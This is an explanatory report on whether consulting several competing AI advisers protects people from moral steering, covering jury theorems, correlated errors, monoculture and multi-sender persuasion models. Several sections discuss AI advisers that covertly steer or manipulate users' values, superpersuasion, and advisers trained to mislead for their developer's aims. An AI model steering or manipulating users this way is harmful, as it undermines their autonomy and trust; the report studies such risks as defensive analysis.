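# Competing AI Advisers as a Check on Moral Steering

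## What the proposal is and what it assumes

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person or an institution consults for help in making a judgement. This report is mostly about moral and political judgements, such as how much a daughter owes her ageing father or what rights a state should give to artificial minds. Most advisers today are chatbots that run on large language models. People increasingly ask them moral questions, and some philosophers expect whole societies to rely on them in settling their long-term values. An adviser in that position could shift people's conclusions without their noticing. One proposed protection is to ask several advisers from different developers and compare the answers.

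### Where an adviser's moral leanings come from

The organisation that trains a model, called its developer, does so in two broad stages. First, the model learns from an enormous body of text. Software shows it a passage, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve later predictions. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any text in a fitting style, whether a sermon, a legal brief or an abusive rant. At this point it can reproduce many moral outlooks, though probably most readily those that take up the most space in the training text.

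Post-training follows, and shapes the model's manner, values and refusals. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its replies, and adjusts it to produce more of what the raters prefer. Some developers also write a statement of principles, often called a constitution, and train the model to follow it. These statements could include a good deal of moral philosophy. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants constitutions to commit models to the true moral theory if there is one, and to a reasonable compromise among theories if there isn't.

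An AI adviser can pick up a moral leaning from its training text, its raters' preferences or a written principle, even if nobody planned it.

### Moral steering

Moral steering means moving someone's moral conclusions towards a position through influence they have not noticed or would not endorse, whether or not anyone intended it. The 2024 review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* treats influence as the broadest category and persuasion as the kind that works through a person's own thinking, unlike coercion. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Steering overlaps heavily with manipulation, but it also includes unintended influence.

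Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should turn down a job abroad because her father is getting frail. The chatbot replies kindly, talks about boundaries and burnout, suggests a care agency, and mentions family duty in half a sentence near the end. She takes the job with a clear conscience. If she had read a serious defence of staying and still gone, the chatbot would not have steered her. But its framing partly determined her choice, and she might well be annoyed to find that out. The chatbot could have framed its answer this way even if nobody at the developer had a view on what people owe their parents.

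The same risk applies to decisions made for a whole civilization. Suppose an international body spends decades deciding what to do with the resources of space, and consults AI throughout. It would have to take some view on population ethics. On the total view, a world is better the more total welfare it contains. On critical-level views, an extra happy life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that the ideal world by critical-level standards might achieve about 1% of the value possible on the total view, while the total view's ideal world might be bad by critical-level standards. An adviser with a slight preference for one of these theories, visible only in its choice of examples and objections, could change the decision.

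Moral advice is also harder to check than most advice. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman imagines an AI adviser telling a government that its vaccine will arrive sooner if it replaces a particular person and cancels a particular regulation. The government already knows it wants the vaccine and can see afterwards whether it came, but it can't test advice about what to want in this way.

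### The long reflection

The idea of societies relying on moral advice owes much to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and what they call the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is of value before it makes irreversible choices. Ord set out the plan in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first bring the risk of its own destruction under lasting control, then reflect for as long as it needs, and only then work to achieve its potential. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the reflection would last, from centuries to millions of years.

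In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill called it "quite a reckless thing" to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would in effect have them serve as advisers, who do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from. People would still judge right and wrong themselves, or hand that judgement over very gradually. Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI eventually, but also asks for a period beforehand in which people decide in consultation with it.

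In the same interview, MacAskill gave a reason why small biases would matter so much. Preference utilitarianism (give people what they want) and hedonistic utilitarianism (give them good experiences) have much the same practical implications today, because people mostly want what makes their lives feel better. If technology let people build almost anything, the best world under one theory might be very different from the best world under the other. A bias too small to matter in advice about a job abroad could then matter a great deal.

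The long reflection has critics, and its proponents have doubts too. The main objection on the EA Forum page is that making humanity safe would already require large irreversible decisions, such as those about global governance or settling space, which the reflection was supposed to inform. In 2018 MacAskill thought such an orderly process was very unlikely. When an interviewer asked Ord whether it would just look like politics, he agreed that there would be fights over it. Some of the reflection may also be hard to speed up. In November 2026 Forethought, the research group where MacAskill now works, published an essay by Stefan Torges on the reflection's length under the line that AI "cannot speed up becoming".

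The question about advisers still matters, because if the big choices are made early and haphazardly, people will probably rely more on AI advice and have less time to examine it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said of a society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings that "I have no clue what that good society looks like". More recently, talking to Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued against aiming at any specific utopia, since locking in today's best guesses would lock in errors that nobody can yet see. Those errors could include ones that came from an AI adviser.

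### Persuasion and the trouble with defending against it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has raised this worry for years. Part of it is that even an AI sincerely trying to help someone think about ethics might come up with an argument that is wrong and extremely persuasive. Machine-learning systems often behave sensibly on familiar inputs and go badly wrong on unusual ones, and Dai suspects that human values do the same.

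The other part concerns deliberate manipulation. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted a particular value, and so can train an AI to get better at instilling it. A defender has a much less clear target to train towards, because nobody knows how to specify the difference between manipulation and a useful conversation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Dai on a possible future in which nobody can join a discussion "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed superpersuasion again, along with the fear that the wisdom of AI systems will lag behind their skill at coding and mathematics.

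Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and who they wish to become, from competition, in which they struggle for money and power. He hopes to decouple the two by having AIs compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while people think in peace. Persuasion undermines this separation because talking to others is a large part of how people deliberate and also how others manipulate them. Christiano offers no clean answer to this problem. He also concedes that competition does some good as a sanity check on people who might otherwise talk themselves into something foolish.

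Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one, so a person whose AI was as capable as the manipulator's could expect a warning. Dai replied that the dangerous attack would look like an ordinary conversation about ethics and would contain a philosophical mistake that neither the target nor the target's AI could detect. Dai also put the loss from failures of deliberation at easily more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the first loss but barely reduce the second.

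Anyone who consults several advisers for protection partly sides with Christiano, because they assume that at least one available adviser can spot another's mistakes.

### The proposal

*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests other defences, including not building highly persuasive systems, banning or labelling manipulative ones, and giving people filters that can tell manipulation from useful information. These require either a law or a tool that detects manipulation. A large part of the appeal of consulting a second adviser is that a user can do it just by opening another browser tab.

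The idea has an academic form and a political one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user, Alice, who must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact and can consult many AI providers whose aims differ from hers in different ways. If the market as a whole comes close enough to her aims, she can do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. Lehrer, who runs the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the political case in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (2025). He opposes making any single ethical code compulsory for all AI, though he wants systems that act on their own in fields such as medicine and litigation to be held to the ethics of the profession. He wants variety among general-purpose systems and hopes that many AIs with different moral educations would "debate and restrain each other". Similar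 hopes for human argument are much older. A review in Prospect of MacAskill's work on the long-term future recommends a society that values moral exploration and lets opinions compete.

Several advisers could protect a person in three ways.

The simplest way competing advisers could help is by cancelling out each other's errors. If one adviser leans towards duty and another towards self-care, someone who hears both will end up nearer the middle than someone who hears only one. This works even if nobody notices any bias. It doesn't correct a common lean, a bias that every adviser on the panel shares, because averaging their advice leaves that bias unchanged.

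Competing advisers may also expose what one of them hides. If one chatbot leaves out the case for staying, the woman with the frail father needs only one other that makes it seriously to notice the omission. The nearest argument for this in the long-reflection literature is about people. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that the powerful reflect better when they face equals who disagree with them instead of yes-men, and that people with rare values can champion insights that everyone else has missed. Its guess is that most of the benefit of facing such equals comes from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred. That guess assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen humans do, and it is disputed whether AI models differ anywhere near that much.

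Users can also leave an adviser they distrust. This could help even people who never compare advisers, since a developer that fears losing its careful customers has a reason to treat the rest properly. But steering is by definition hard to notice, so users will leave over it only if something else reveals it first. A sufficiently persuasive adviser might keep its users' trust while misleading them.

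### What has to be true

The proposal rests on four assumptions:

- Advisers differ, so that a second one adds something the first did not supply.
- They differ in the direction that matters. Two chatbots might disagree about tax policy and tone while both treat every family question as a matter of individual choice.
- People consult more than one, which few seem to do at present.
- People weigh disagreement well. They could instead pick the answer they liked, or conclude that ethics is all opinion and stop thinking about it.

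The proposal can fail if one of these conditions fails, even when the others hold. Even perfectly diverse advisers don't protect a user who consults only one of them, unless the risk of losing users deters providers from steering. A conscientious user who consults five nearly identical advisers may end up worse off than a user who consults one, because five matching answers feel like confirmation.

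Having several AI advisers protects people only to the extent that the advisers offer different views. A person who asks three apps may be consulting a single model, since an app can resell another company's model under its own name. Several models may come from one developer and share much the same training text and post-training. Separate developers can still use overlapping text, or practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Lehrer assumes that leading models already differ in architecture, alignment philosophy and governance, and that even copies of one model can develop distinct temperaments with different users. The first claim is about developers and their methods, so even if it is true, it doesn't establish how much the models' moral advice differs.

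### What each kind of evidence can show

We can work out from theory how much protection competing advisers would give against moral steering if their errors were independent or their aims suitably spread, but not whether real advisers meet those conditions. Knowing how developers build models gives us reasons to expect advisers to be similar or different, but it is not enough to determine how similar they are.

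Tests of what models say can directly measure how often the models agree, or which way they lean compared with some group of people, but only for the models and questions tested. Researchers can rarely count moral errors, because moral questions have no answer key. Without one, it is also hard to interpret agreement. One Forethought podcast on whether to hand the most important decisions to AI discusses looking for convergence across AIs' "epistemic constitutions", their guiding rules for reasoning. Convergence among independent reasoners would be some evidence of truth, but models trained in similar ways might converge only because of that training. The podcast also discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

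Experiments with people can show what someone does with conflicting advice, which no test of models can. But an experiment is short, and steering during a long reflection would build up over years. Market data show how many advisers people use and whose models those advisers run on, but contain little about what people ask or whether they compare the replies. Media ownership rules provide a long record of governments trying to protect the range of opinion by limiting who owns what, and AI has no such record yet. Lessons from that record apply only partly to AI, because a newspaper prints the same page for all its readers, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each.

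## How much several advisers add when their errors are shared

The classic argument for consulting many judges is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

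If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, the figure rises to 83.7%.

### Voters who share influences

Two advisers that never communicate may still not be independent, because something may have influenced both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the usual causes of dependence, and notes that they mostly push errors in the same direction. For example, if one juror believes a plausible liar, the others probably do too.

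One way to repair the jury theorem is to assume only that jurors' errors are independent given the influences they share. Two jurors who heard the same lying witness might still make their remaining mistakes independently. But the theorem then also requires each juror to be right more often than not under every set of shared influences, and jurors who hear a convincing liar won't be. Accounting for more shared influences therefore makes the independence assumption more plausible but the competence assumption less plausible.

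Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, weaken the competence condition instead. Members may be worse than a coin toss on some questions, as long as their chance of being right is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. Large crowds are then "fallible but better than small groups", because their accuracy rises with size but approaches a ceiling below certainty. The ceiling is the probability that the shared influences favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

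For example, suppose that on nine moral questions in ten the advisers' common background is helpful and each is right 75% of the time, while on the tenth it is misleading and each is right 25% of the time. Each adviser is then right 70% of the time overall. The majority of three advisers is right 77.5% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel is right almost 90% of the time. But on the misleading questions, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate, and a very large panel is almost always wrong.

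In the 1990s Krishna Ladha modelled dependence more directly, using the correlations between pairs of voters, and found conditions under which less correlated voters reach better majority decisions. The remaining question is how much a given amount of correlation reduces the accuracy of majority decisions.

### The effective number of advisers

The harm from shared errors is easiest to see when advisers give numbers. Suppose each one rates, from 0 to 100, how heavily a daughter's duty to her frail father should weigh in a decision. Let each adviser's errors have variance σ² across questions, and let r be the error correlation, which measures how much two advisers tend to err in the same direction on the same questions.

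The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With n advisers there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If m advisers were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisers, meaning the number of independent advisers that would be as informative as the correlated panel:

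effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0 this is n, and with r = 1 it is 1 however many advisers there are. For any r above zero, it cannot exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation | Three advisers | Ten advisers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

The last row uses the average correlation that Spiro (2026) found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* between the forecasting errors of three older models from different developers. At that correlation, consulting two more advisers is equivalent to adding about a fifth of an independent one.

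Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to calculate this smaller number for nine models from seven model families. The models answered questions about language rather than ethics, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6.

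The effective number measures how much noise averaging removes, not how often the panel is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different developers had an effective number of only 1.41, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven that mixed leading models with small, freely downloadable ones had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The small models made different mistakes, but they also made many more. Someone who chooses an unusual adviser only for its independence may get worse advice.

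### Voting when advisers copy

The same loss occurs when advisers vote. In an older model of dependent voters, the others copy an opinion leader with some probability. A variant with simpler arithmetic has three advisers who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. With probability c, all three give a single shared answer, which is also right 70% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then c.

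The majority is right 70% of the time when the advisers copy and 78.4% of the time when they don't. At c = 0.77, its overall accuracy is 0.77 × 70% + 0.23 × 78.4%, or about 71.9%. The second and third advisers together add about two percentage points, whereas independent ones would add more than eight.

Users may care more about how far to trust a unanimous answer. Suppose a user initially thinks yes and no are equally likely, and all three advisers then answer yes. If the advisers are independent, they would all say yes with probability 0.343 when yes is right and 0.027 when it is wrong. The ratio is about 12.7, so the user should be about 93% confident in yes. At c = 0.77, the two probabilities are about 0.618 and 0.237, the ratio is about 2.6, and the user should be 72% confident. A single adviser who answers yes gives a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, and the user should be 70% confident.

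In this model, adding more advisers who all agree doesn't help either. Ten unanimous advisers give a ratio of about 2.36, slightly lower than the ratio for three. Ten independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would rarely all agree, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that they copied.

Kohli's nine judges showed a similar shortfall, although real models don't toss a coin to decide whether to copy. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

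### Why a common lean survives averaging

The errors so far have varied from question to question, but a panel can also share a lean that persists across questions. Suppose the daughter's duty deserves a weight of 60, but the advisers' answers all scatter around 45. As she consults more advisers, the scatter averages out and she grows more confident in 45.

In symbols, if each adviser's answer is the truth plus a shared lean b plus individual noise, the expected squared error of the average is

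b² + (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Adding advisers shrinks only the second term. The theorem that the average of many estimates converges on the truth assumes that each estimate is right on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption both essential and suspicious.

The correlation r measures how advisers' errors vary together around their own averages, so it doesn't detect a shared bias. If two advisers both understate duty by 15 points on every question, with independent noise on top, their error correlation is zero. The effective number of advisers on a panel like this would equal the actual number, but the panel would still mislead everyone who used it.

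Spiro's three models all overestimated how often the answer to a forecasting question would be yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of about 11 points, worse than the least biased model alone. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) split a panel's error into the same two parts, a shared average error and the variation around it. They tested how well 32 models reproduced the spread of human answers to questions about language. Depending on the task, the panel did about as well as two to four randomly drawn human answers. By their extrapolation, it was already within about 6% of the best that any number of similar models could do.

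To remove a bias that all the advisers share, a user needs either an adviser biased the other way or some outside knowledge of the truth. Forecasters get that knowledge when the event happens, but there may be no such moment in ethics.

### When everyone picks the best adviser

Even people who never compare advisers can lose something if they all use the same one. Sharing an adviser is a form of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same or closely similar algorithms. The usual worry is that a sudden shock will make every copy fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm without any shock, even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

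In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but both firms would get the identical list from it, while human evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The argument goes as follows:

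1. If the rival uses a human, a firm should use the algorithm. The two rankings are independent either way, so the more accurate one wins.
2. If the rival uses the algorithm, the choice is harder. A firm that uses it too and hires second gets the list's second choice. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the firm would do better with a fresh opinion. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would do better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good.
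3. Suppose the algorithm has exactly that accuracy and both firms use it. One firm can switch to a human at no cost. If its rival then switches as well, the first firm gains, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Since the firms are in the same position, both do better with humans than they did with the algorithm.
4. Now make the algorithm very slightly more accurate. Each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would still be better off if neither used it.

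The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when its rival is less accurate. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking but not all. In one well-known model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With some kinds of noise and enough candidates, a firm may do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

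The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are often small. One case with three candidates loses about 4% of total welfare. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. They could also construct cases in which a positive total becomes negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk there.

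The harm in this model comes from rivalry over candidates, which much moral advice doesn't involve. The daughter loses nothing if a stranger gets the same advice about his own father. Moral inquiry fits the model better. Suppose ten foundations each want to find a neglected moral problem to work on. If they all consult the most accurate adviser, they work down the same list, and a cause that this adviser wrongly ranks low gets no attention from anyone. No foundation has much reason to switch to a less accurate adviser for the sake of variety, because most of the benefit would go to others. The same people might also be neglected repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how models can all fail a rare group that is missing from their shared data.

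### What counts as an error in ethics

All these calculations assume that advice can be right or wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Moral realists, who think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes, can accept this assumption in principle and say that an adviser errs when its answer departs from the truth. In practice, though, nobody has a list of correct answers from which to calculate r or detect a lean.

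The theorems don't require realism, though. Constructivists hold that people in some sense make moral facts, for instance through the principles a society has settled on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such facts would work just as well, provided the society made them before the group starts deciding. The correct answer must not depend on who is in the group, how they deliberate or how they combine their votes.

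Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can still judge advice by a personal standard. The daughter might count advice as mistaken if it leads her away from what she would conclude after hearing the best case on each side. An adviser could then be right for her and wrong for her brother, and a panel's shared bias would be different for each of them.

But this standard can easily violate the requirement that the answer not depend on the process. If "correct" means whatever she concludes after talking to her advisers, they help set the standard she judges them by, and successful steering would never count as an error. The long reflection has the same problem on a larger scale if people define the right values as whatever values it produces. To say that advisers led it astray, they need to describe a good reflection without mentioning its result, for example as one in which nobody concealed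 a serious argument.

### When agreement is evidence of insight

Agreement supports a conclusion to the extent that the advisers would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. This depends a lot on whether advisers that make mistakes give different wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took twelve candidate solutions from one model to each of 30 competition mathematics problems and tested ways of choosing among them. Picking the model's own most frequent answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Picking the answer favoured by a panel of models from different families was right on 56.7%, the highest score any method could have reached with those candidates. A difficult calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that get the same number have probably all done it correctly.

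Liu also gives a formula for how often the whole panel gives the same wrong answer, an error that checking for agreement cannot catch. It multiplies the chance that all n advisers are wrong by sⁿ, where s is the chance that a wrong adviser gives the most common wrong answer. For three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.77, the formula gives a rate of about 23% if wrong advisers always give that answer. If they give it only half the time, the rate is about 3%. In Liu's tests, the panel was unanimously wrong on none of the problems from that competition but on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

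Many moral questions probably resemble the bad case. They often have only two possible answers, so advisers who are wrong all give the same wrong answer, and advisers can easily mistake the conventional opinion of their time for the right one. Three advisers trained on the writings of a slaveholding society might all have condoned slavery whether or not it was wrong, in which case their agreement would have been no evidence that it was acceptable.

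Agreement is stronger evidence when the advisers' shared background would have pushed them toward the opposite view. If those same three advisers had all condemned slavery, their training text would not have explained it well, and it would be more likely that they had noticed something. It wouldn't be proof, since post-training or some other shared influence might explain their agreement.

The effective number of advisers is based only on their verdicts, but advisers can also give reasons, which a user can examine without trusting the adviser. A second adviser that gives an argument the first left out can therefore be useful even if their verdicts almost always match.

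Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one adviser says she is obliged to stay and another says she isn't, and the question has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their training.

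## Rival advisers who each want to persuade

An adviser can also mislead someone on purpose. A developer might train a model to promote the developer's politics, or a model might emerge from training with aims nobody intended. Economists have studied advisers with their own aims since the 1980s and worked out some conditions under which competition between them reveals the truth.

### When rivalry brings out the truth

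Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can leave things out but can't lie, like sellers whose claims a buyer can check. A sophisticated buyer may need only one seller. She knows what he wants and assumes the worst about anything he doesn't mention, so he gains nothing by keeping quiet. A naive buyer, who takes what she hears at face value, needs rival sellers. She will still decide correctly if, for every wrong decision, at least one informed seller would prefer the right one and can prove the case for it. The model fits the problem of omitted arguments quite well, except that advisers can rarely prove a moral claim.

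Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, considered advisers who start out ignorant and choose what to investigate. Their investigations cost nothing and can take any form, the decision maker sees which ones they chose, and they can prove what they found. Each adviser can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so no outcome is stable if some adviser would prefer the decision maker to know more. Competition increases when advisers stop colluding, when more of them join, or when their aims move further apart. None of these changes makes the outcome less informative, though they may not make it more informative. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second persuader increased both the information revealed and the decision maker's payoff, but the persuaders still withheld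 some information.

Moral advice is often closer to what economists call cheap talk, in which advisers face no direct penalty for what they say and nobody can verify it. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two biased experts can still reveal everything they know if the question has more than one dimension. Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the example of the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which environmentalists talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and the car industry about jobs.

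The method is to believe each expert only where that expert's interests match one's own. Suppose a foundation wants to know how much to spend on animals and how much on future generations. One adviser exaggerates the case for animals but is neutral about future generations, and the other does the reverse. The foundation takes its figure for animals from the second adviser and its figure for future generations from the first, and neither adviser gains by lying. The method works for biases of any size, as long as the two experts' biases don't point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Battaglini found no equally robust way to get the whole truth from two strongly biased experts when the answer lies on a single scale, such as how heavily a daughter's duty should weigh from 0 to 100.

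The method also assumes no limits on what the decision maker can choose. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, so the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. If the two figures add up to more than the budget, at least one analyst has lied, but she can't tell which. When the biases are large, she may have no response that deters both from lying. The foundation would have the same problem, since it can't spend more than it has. It would also need to know which way each adviser leans, and few people know that about a chatbot.

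### A market of misaligned advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania and Cornell, applies this tradition to AI. Its game has five steps:

1. Each AI provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond at any point in any conversation.
2. The user, Alice, sees all the rules and decides how she will question the models and use their answers.
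3. Chance determines the facts. Alice observes some of them and the models observe others, but nobody directly sees the state of the world, y, that determines which action is best.
4. Alice talks to each model separately and then takes an action, a.
5. Alice receives a payoff u(a, y), and each provider i receives its own payoff Uᵢ(a, y). All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The central assumption is the convex hull condition, which requires that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to Alice's. Formally, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

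|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The convex hull is the set of all such weighted averages, and ε measures how far Alice's aims are from the nearest one. For example, several drug companies might each sponsor a medical AI that aims to help patients recover but also favours the sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out and the average matches the aims of a conscientious doctor.

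### Opposite biases and a shared bias

Suppose the woman with the frail father doesn't know whether he would manage with a care agency. She wants to stay if he needs her and go abroad if he doesn't. One adviser overvalues staying by 0.2 and undervalues going by 0.2, and the other does the opposite.

| | He needs her: stay | He needs her: go | He would manage: stay | He would manage: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
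| Her own aims | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Duty adviser | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Career adviser | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The duty adviser always prefers that she stay and the career adviser always prefers that she go, but the average of their preferences exactly matches her own aims, so ε is zero.

Say there is a 40% chance that her father needs her. With no information she would go and get an average payoff of 0.52, compared with 0.6 if she knew the truth. If both advisers keep quiet, the duty adviser gets only 0.32. It could get 0.56 by telling her the truth, or about 0.64 by also saying that her father needs her in nearly two thirds of the cases where he doesn't. She would still follow this advice, because the claim that he needs her would be true slightly more than half the time. But the career adviser would then get only about 0.40, and it could get 0.64 by revealing the truth.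 The advisers stop changing their advice only when she has enough information to choose correctly every time.

If the duty adviser is replaced with a second career adviser, whose bias is 0.3 compared with the first's 0.2, every weighted average of the two favours going even when her father needs her. The closest fit puts all the weight on the milder adviser and leaves ε at 0.2.

Neither adviser has a reason to speak up, because if both stay silent she goes, which both prefer. The milder adviser gets 0.72 by staying silent and would get 0.64 by revealing the truth. Both telling the truth would also be stable, since neither could hide what the other had revealed, but both would do worse. Adding a hundred more advisers with the same lean wouldn't make silence less stable.

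### What Alice is guaranteed

The paper compares Alice's payoff with what she would get from one perfectly aligned adviser and proves a guarantee for each of three kinds of user.

If Alice is fully strategic, she consults every adviser and draws the right conclusions from what she hears. If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach her which action is best, her payoff in any stable outcome is at most 2ε below what she would get from that adviser.

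The proof relies on the fact that, in a stable outcome, no provider can gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. Each provider therefore gets at least as much from the actual outcome as it would from the ideal one, and the same is true of any weighted average of the providers. One such average is within ε of Alice's own aims. Since this approximation can be off by ε for each outcome, the actual outcome is at most 2ε worse for her than the ideal one. With the two career advisers, this guarantees her only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is useless because she would get 0.4 even if she made the wrong choice every time.

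**A boundedly rational user.** Alice honestly reports her current estimate of each action's value in every round. She tends to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best. The probability that she picks an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times its estimated value, so a higher λ means more reliable choices. She may lose 2ε as before, plus an amount due to errors in her estimates and up to ln(number of actions)/λ due to imperfect choice. With two actions and λ = 10, the loss from imperfect choice is at most about 0.07. To bound her estimation errors, the proof also requires, roughly, that her information and the advisers' overlap, so that neither is useful only in combination with the other.

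In another version, Alice evaluates all the advisers beforehand and uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε, and this time the proof needs no assumption about how informative a perfect adviser could be. If she lost more, some provider would gain by offering the ideal rule, and she would switch to it.

This last guarantee supports the hope that competition could protect even people who never compare answers. But Alice has to be able to tell which adviser serves her best, and with moral advice she may not be able to tell even after seeing the outcome.

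### Does the condition hold?

To test the convex hull condition on moral questions, the researchers took 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset for testing moral judgement in AI. They told an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to act as an everyday person with common sense and rate each action from 0, definitely wrong, to 100, definitely right. These ratings stood in for the human's values. They then had a related model rephrase the prompt 100 times and created 100 advisers by giving GPT-4.1 mini each new version. The best weighted combination of these advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single one.

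The same model played both the "human" and the advisers in this test, with different instructions for each role, so any bias built into the model affected both sides and couldn't be detected as error. The researchers got similar results with advisers based on six distinct outlooks, including those of a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist and a legal analyst, but these were still prompts to one model.

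The other tests used real human data. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the best combinations of 100 prompted advisers predicted the average human rating with 71–75% less error than the best single adviser. For OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew surveys of American opinion, the researchers compared individual respondents with nine language models. The best combination of models again matched people better than any single model. This test is the most relevant of the three because it compares real people's opinions with those of different models.

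All of them measure average error, while the theorem requires a good fit for every action and every state. Halving a large error may still leave a large one. The researchers found the weights by fitting them to answers they already had. The theorem holds even if Alice doesn't know the weights, but a user who simply averages several answers may do badly. On MovieLens, the simple average was worse than the best single adviser.

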